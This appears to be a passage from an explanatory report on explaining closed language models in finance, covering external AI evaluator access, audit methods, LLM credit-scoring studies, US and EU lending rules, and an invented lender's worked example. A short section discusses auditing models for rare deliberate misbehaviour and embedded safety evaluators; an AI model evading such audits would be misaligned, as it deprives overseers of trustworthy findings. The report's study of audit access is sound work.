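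The evaluators could still disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks were low but calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The evaluators also had the right to say whether a finding depended on redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits on its four months of work at OpenAI. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much they are taking on trust, but not to repeat the analysis.

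### Whether audits need more than queries

Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending a model questions and reading its answers is not enough to audit it rigorously. An auditor limited to this may miss failures on inputs nobody tried, can't study the system's components separately, and has to rely on explanation methods that often mislead. With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for failures, examine activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to have documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

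Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even thorough tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which are not in the weights.

The usual objection to wider access is that it could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and others answered that companies could let auditors work on site or run their analyses through a restricted interface, under legal agreements. OpenAI's pilot uses a secure on-site environment, which suggests that the risk can be at least partly managed. The objection is stronger against giving thousands of university researchers the same access.

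Another reply is that access alone doesn't make an audit good. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed the need for expertise suited to the system and methods consistent enough to compare. Solaiman also said that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who studies only the network may misjudge the product. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

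An auditor with full access could still produce a mistaken explanation, because there are doubts about tools such as sparse autoencoders. Those doubts are a reason to test white-box explanations, and the tests also require access to the weights.

The level of access needed to study forecasting depends on the claim being tested. Researchers can use queries to show that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy depends on company names, but not to identify the internal mechanism that uses those names. A safety auditor looking for rare, deliberate misbehaviour has a much stronger case for access to a model's internals than a fund that wants to know which cues drive 10,000 ordinary forecasts.

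### What a university, a fund or a bank can do

A university can usually avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight model from the start. It may not need its own hardware to run a large one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, hosts open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. The service can't do this for GPT-6 Astra without the weights.

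Fully open models also give researchers access to training data and code. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's data and code to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, then test targeted fixes. Other researchers can examine the same materials, but they can't examine those behind Goodfire's work inside OpenAI.

A fund or bank that depends on a closed model has fewer choices. It can't count on the embedded evaluators to explain the model's forecasts, because they are studying safety and the companies choose whom to admit. It can use a stand-in model to generate ideas and test each one by editing the closed model's inputs. A large bank might also negotiate for a fixed version or longer notice before retirement, but access to activations would be a much bigger concession.

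The fund could instead make its forecasts with an open-weight model, so that the model being explained is the one placing the trades. If the open model is right on 53% of new headlines and the closed model on 54%, the fund can estimate what the lost percentage point would cost and decide whether being able to inspect the model is worth that much. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when a model was downloaded, keeping a copy if possible, and reporting the hardware and software. They add that if the search tool and other components are also open, researchers can work out what each contributes.

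## Explaining lending decisions and satisfying supervisors

A lender that refuses someone a loan usually has to give that person reasons, and bank examiners may ask how the lender tested its model. A fund, by contrast, can trade on a forecast that nobody can explain, though it loses money if the forecast is wrong. The table shows what four people need from an explanation and how much access to the model each explanation requires.

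| Who asks | What they need to know | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Which facts led to the refusal | Changing facts in that application | Text answers; token probabilities make it much cheaper |
| Risk officer | Whether the model will keep working | Accuracy on new loans by type of borrower; rerunning a fixed set of cases | Text answers from a stable version |
| Supervisor | Who approved the model, on what evidence, and who answers for it | Records of versions, tests, decisions and human review | The lender's own files and the developer's documents |
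| Portfolio manager | When to ignore a forecast | Ranking by confidence; past accuracy by type of news | Token probabilities, or many repeated requests |

Access to the weights would help the risk officer most. A model might depend on a cue that works only while jobs are plentiful, and its past accuracy wouldn't reveal this before a recession. A probe might reveal it, although the feature labels in Tatsat and Shater's loan-note experiment were too broad to rely on.

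A portfolio manager can also check the facts in a model's written analysis. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a paper from Spain's securities supervisor, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the shares in the IBEX-35 index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They bought the top five and sold short the bottom five. The chatbots misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next and used outdated or invented information. They could beat the market when people guided them and corrected their reasoning, but those people may also have improved the choice of shares. The results are also imprecise, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from ten months of returns would have a standard error of about 1.1. Still, a manager who finds a wrong price-earnings ratio in an analysis has a good reason to ignore the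 forecast.

### Language models as credit scorers

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three small open-weight models with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. The data covered about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016 through LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. LightGBM was trained on 80% of the loans. The language models received no examples, only a prompt with 21 details about an applicant and a request for the probability of full repayment.

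On the remaining loans, LightGBM had an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. LightGBM was trained on more than 300,000 labelled examples, so the result doesn't show which approach would predict better with little data. The random split also put loans from the same years in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than predicting future defaults.

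LendingClub's own risk grade for each loan was among the most important inputs for most of the models, so those models were partly repeating a judgment the lender had already made. An applicant would learn very little from a refusal notice that gave "grade" as the reason.

The same team studied the models' explanations more fully in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025). They used data on the LendingClub test loans, 7,027 Polish companies (3.9% went bankrupt) and 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong (2.1% did not have their licenses renewed the next month). They asked four models from 2023 and 2024 whether each numerical input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect.

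They then calculated Shapley values for 250 cases per task and correlated each input's value with its share of the prediction. They counted correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral. The table shows how many inputs each model described correctly when it also had to give a reason. The last column gives the total for the three tasks.

| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | License renewal | Total |
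|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Random guessing would get 16 of the 47 right, give or take three. Gemma clearly did better, Llama may have, and the other two did not. When the models didn't have to give a reason, average agreement ranged from 25% to 50%.

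The wording of the question may have lowered these scores. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" outcome was bankruptcy, so a model that called high profits "positive" because they are good for a company would have been marked wrong. In the loan task, the positive outcome was repayment, which is also the good outcome, and Llama and Mistral did much better. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspect that the models reacted to words such as "profit" and "liabilities" in the input names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. Another simple check would be to ask the models whether a higher value makes bankruptcy more likely.

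The test also concerns the general direction of each input's effect. A model could be right that debt usually counts against borrowers and still give the wrong reason for refusing a particular one. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues compared stated and measured directions for only two inputs, and these mostly agreed. The exception was Gemma. Gemma's explanation was that a high debt-to-income ratio reduces the chance of repayment, but its Shapley values at high ratios were positive.

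Shapley values can mislead too. LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment rose with the interest rate, while the language models treated a higher rate as lowering that chance. Interest rates and risk grades carry much of the same information, so the Shapley value of one depends on how the model uses the other. A lender should check for such overlaps before it lists the factors with the largest Shapley values in a notice.

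These calculations are also expensive. The team's method takes about 440 requests for one application with 21 inputs, which would cost about $6 at GPT-6 Astra's prices if each request used 400 input tokens and 200 output tokens. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues advise against using language models for credit decisions without safeguards, particularly when the lender needs faithful explanations. They tested small models that newer ones now outperform, but the same test would work on a current model.

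### What US rules require

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

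The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* describes changes to the rules on disparate impact (policies that harm one group more than others), discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, but not refusal notices. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that these changes badly weaken fair-lending enforcement. In a separate rule on small-business lending, the bureau dropped denial reasons from the data lenders must report, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. This makes it harder for officials to compare refusals across lenders.

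In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies also replaced the 2011 guidance on bank models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes sound practice as testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. For some models, it says, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than examining the theory behind them. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers validating their products sound practice.

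However, the guidance excludes generative AI as novel and rapidly evolving, so it covers a large bank's validation of LightGBM but not of GPT-6. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

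In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers generative AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. The framework includes credit decisions and bases the level of control on possible harm rather than on how sophisticated the model is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one factor a bank may consider when rating a use's risk. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but it shows what examiners may ask about.

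The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework says that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, so the bank must still give reasons. But that statement gives examiners no way to judge whether the reasons are true.

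State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their examiners have their own guide to inspecting AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the guide sets out questions, documents and risk tiers.

### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this date applies both to providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their name, and to deployers, which use it.

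Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, build in logging and supply instructions that let users interpret the output. A lender using such a system must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first using the system, the lender must also assess its effects on people's rights. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it.

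A lender that builds its own credit scorer on a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 may count as the scorer's provider. It would then have to document the scorer's general logic and main design choices, including those of the underlying model, which it can't inspect. The model developer's documentation would help, but it wouldn't identify the features behind a loan refusal.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an account of internal mechanisms? |
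|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | In force | No, only the factors that actually led to the refusal |
| US model risk guidance | In effect, but not binding and not for generative AI | No, though interpretability measures are an option |
| OCC examiner framework | In use by examiners, with no requirements for banks | No |
| EU AI Act | Credit-scoring duties start December 2, 2027 | No, though providers must document the system's general logic |

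### One lender's file

Eastmoor, an invented US lender, wants GPT-6 Luna to assess applications that come with letters and bank statements. It sets reasoning effort to "none" to get token probabilities, and asks the model to answer A if the applicant will probably repay and B otherwise. It decides, using results from past loans, to refuse applicants when the model gives A a probability below 0.75.

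The file starts with the model's name, settings and full prompt, and Eastmoor saves every answer. Because OpenAI can change a model without renaming it, Eastmoor also reruns the same 200 old applications every week. If their average probability shifts more than it normally does between reruns, Eastmoor stops using the model and repeats its tests before resuming.

Eastmoor uses 5,000 of its own past loans to check whether the model is predicting from memory. The outcomes of these loans are private, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, but that data does cover what happened to the economy in 2020. Eastmoor therefore measures how well the model ranks borrowers who took out loans in the same month. Information that 2020 was a bad year can't improve that ranking much, but information about which industries suffered still could.

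Loans with outcomes after the training cutoff would give a cleaner test. But it can take three years to learn whether a borrower repays a three-year loan, and OpenAI may retire the model before then, so Eastmoor might never finish a full test of one version. It uses missed payments in the first six months as an early measure and records this as a limitation. It also compares the model with its existing scoring program on the same loans. If the language model does no better, there is little reason to continue.

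Suppose an applicant, Dana Reyes, gets a probability of 0.71 and fails. Eastmoor replaces four facts, one at a time, with values typical of approved borrowers.

| Change to the application | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 25% instead of 38% | 0.79 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 0.76 |
| Four years in current job instead of eight months | 0.73 |
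| No letter about the job change | 0.72 |
| All four changes | 0.88 |

Four facts have only 16 combinations, so Eastmoor can run them all and calculate exact Shapley values. The four changes together add 1.10 to the log-odds. Debt accounts for 0.55 of this, the missed payment for 0.33, time in the job for 0.15 and the letter for 0.07.

Eastmoor then tests whether the result is stable. Twenty identical requests give similar probabilities, between 0.70 and 0.72. But when Eastmoor lists the four facts in all 24 orders, the probability ranges from 0.66 to 0.77, and in three orders Reyes would have passed. Debt has the largest Shapley value in every order, so the main reason is more stable than the decision. Because the decision depends partly on the order of the facts, a loan officer reviews the case. If the officer refuses the loan too, the notice must also reflect the officer's reasons.

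When asked to explain its answer, the model lists Reyes's short time in the job first and debt second, but the tests don't support that ranking. If the officer agrees with the reasons the tests identified, the notice should cite high debt relative to income and the recent missed payment, regardless of the model's explanation.

A single application can't show whether the model treats groups differently, so Eastmoor changes names, addresses and other clues to group membership in 2,000 applications and compares approval rates, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did. It also counts reversed decisions in both directions, to allow for borderline cases.

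The last page of the file records what Eastmoor doesn't know, including what was in the training data and how the model combines facts internally. It also lists the manager responsible, the events that require new tests, and the scoring program that will replace the model if OpenAI withdraws it. Reyes needs only the reasons in the notice, while the risk officer needs the weekly reruns and the results on new loans. An examiner may want to see the whole file.

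### Extracting facts for a simpler model

Eastmoor could instead have the language model read the documents and fill in a form, then let a simple formula make the prediction:

log-odds of repayment = 2.5 − 4 × debt ratio − 0.4 × missed payments + 0.005 × months in job

Reyes has a debt ratio of 0.38, one missed payment and eight months in the job. The log-odds are 0.62 and the probability is 0.65, so Eastmoor still refuses the loan. To find the reasons, it can compare Reyes with applicants who only just passed, a method that Regulation B's commentary accepts for scoring systems. Suppose those applicants average a debt ratio of 0.31, half a missed payment and 20 months in the job. Reyes loses 0.28 for debt, 0.20 for missed payments and 0.06 for time in the job. These figures add up to the whole gap between Reyes and those applicants, and Eastmoor can calculate them without querying the language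 model again.

Reyes can also dispute the facts. If the language model counted a loan that Reyes had already paid off, and the true debt ratio was 0.25, the probability would be 0.76 and Reyes would pass. When the language model makes the decision directly, such a mistake can go unnoticed because the model gives only a single probability.

This design works only if the form asks for facts. A field such as "job stability: low" would let the language model make a hidden judgment that the formula then treats as data. Eastmoor's staff should check a sample of forms against the documents and compare error rates between groups of applicants. If the model misreads irregular pay more often than salaries, the formula will use wrong figures more often for self-employed applicants.

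A simple formula may also predict less well, because it leaves out the letter about the job change and any unusual situation that the form has no field for. The two credit studies don't show how much this matters, because their inputs were already in tables and the language models had no documents to read. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suggest piloting language models as one input to a hybrid system, alongside an independent scoring model and regular audits. Eastmoor could run both designs on the same past applications and compare how well they rank borrowers. Because a closed model's refusals are so hard to explain, the direct design would be worth using only if it ranked borrowers clearly better.
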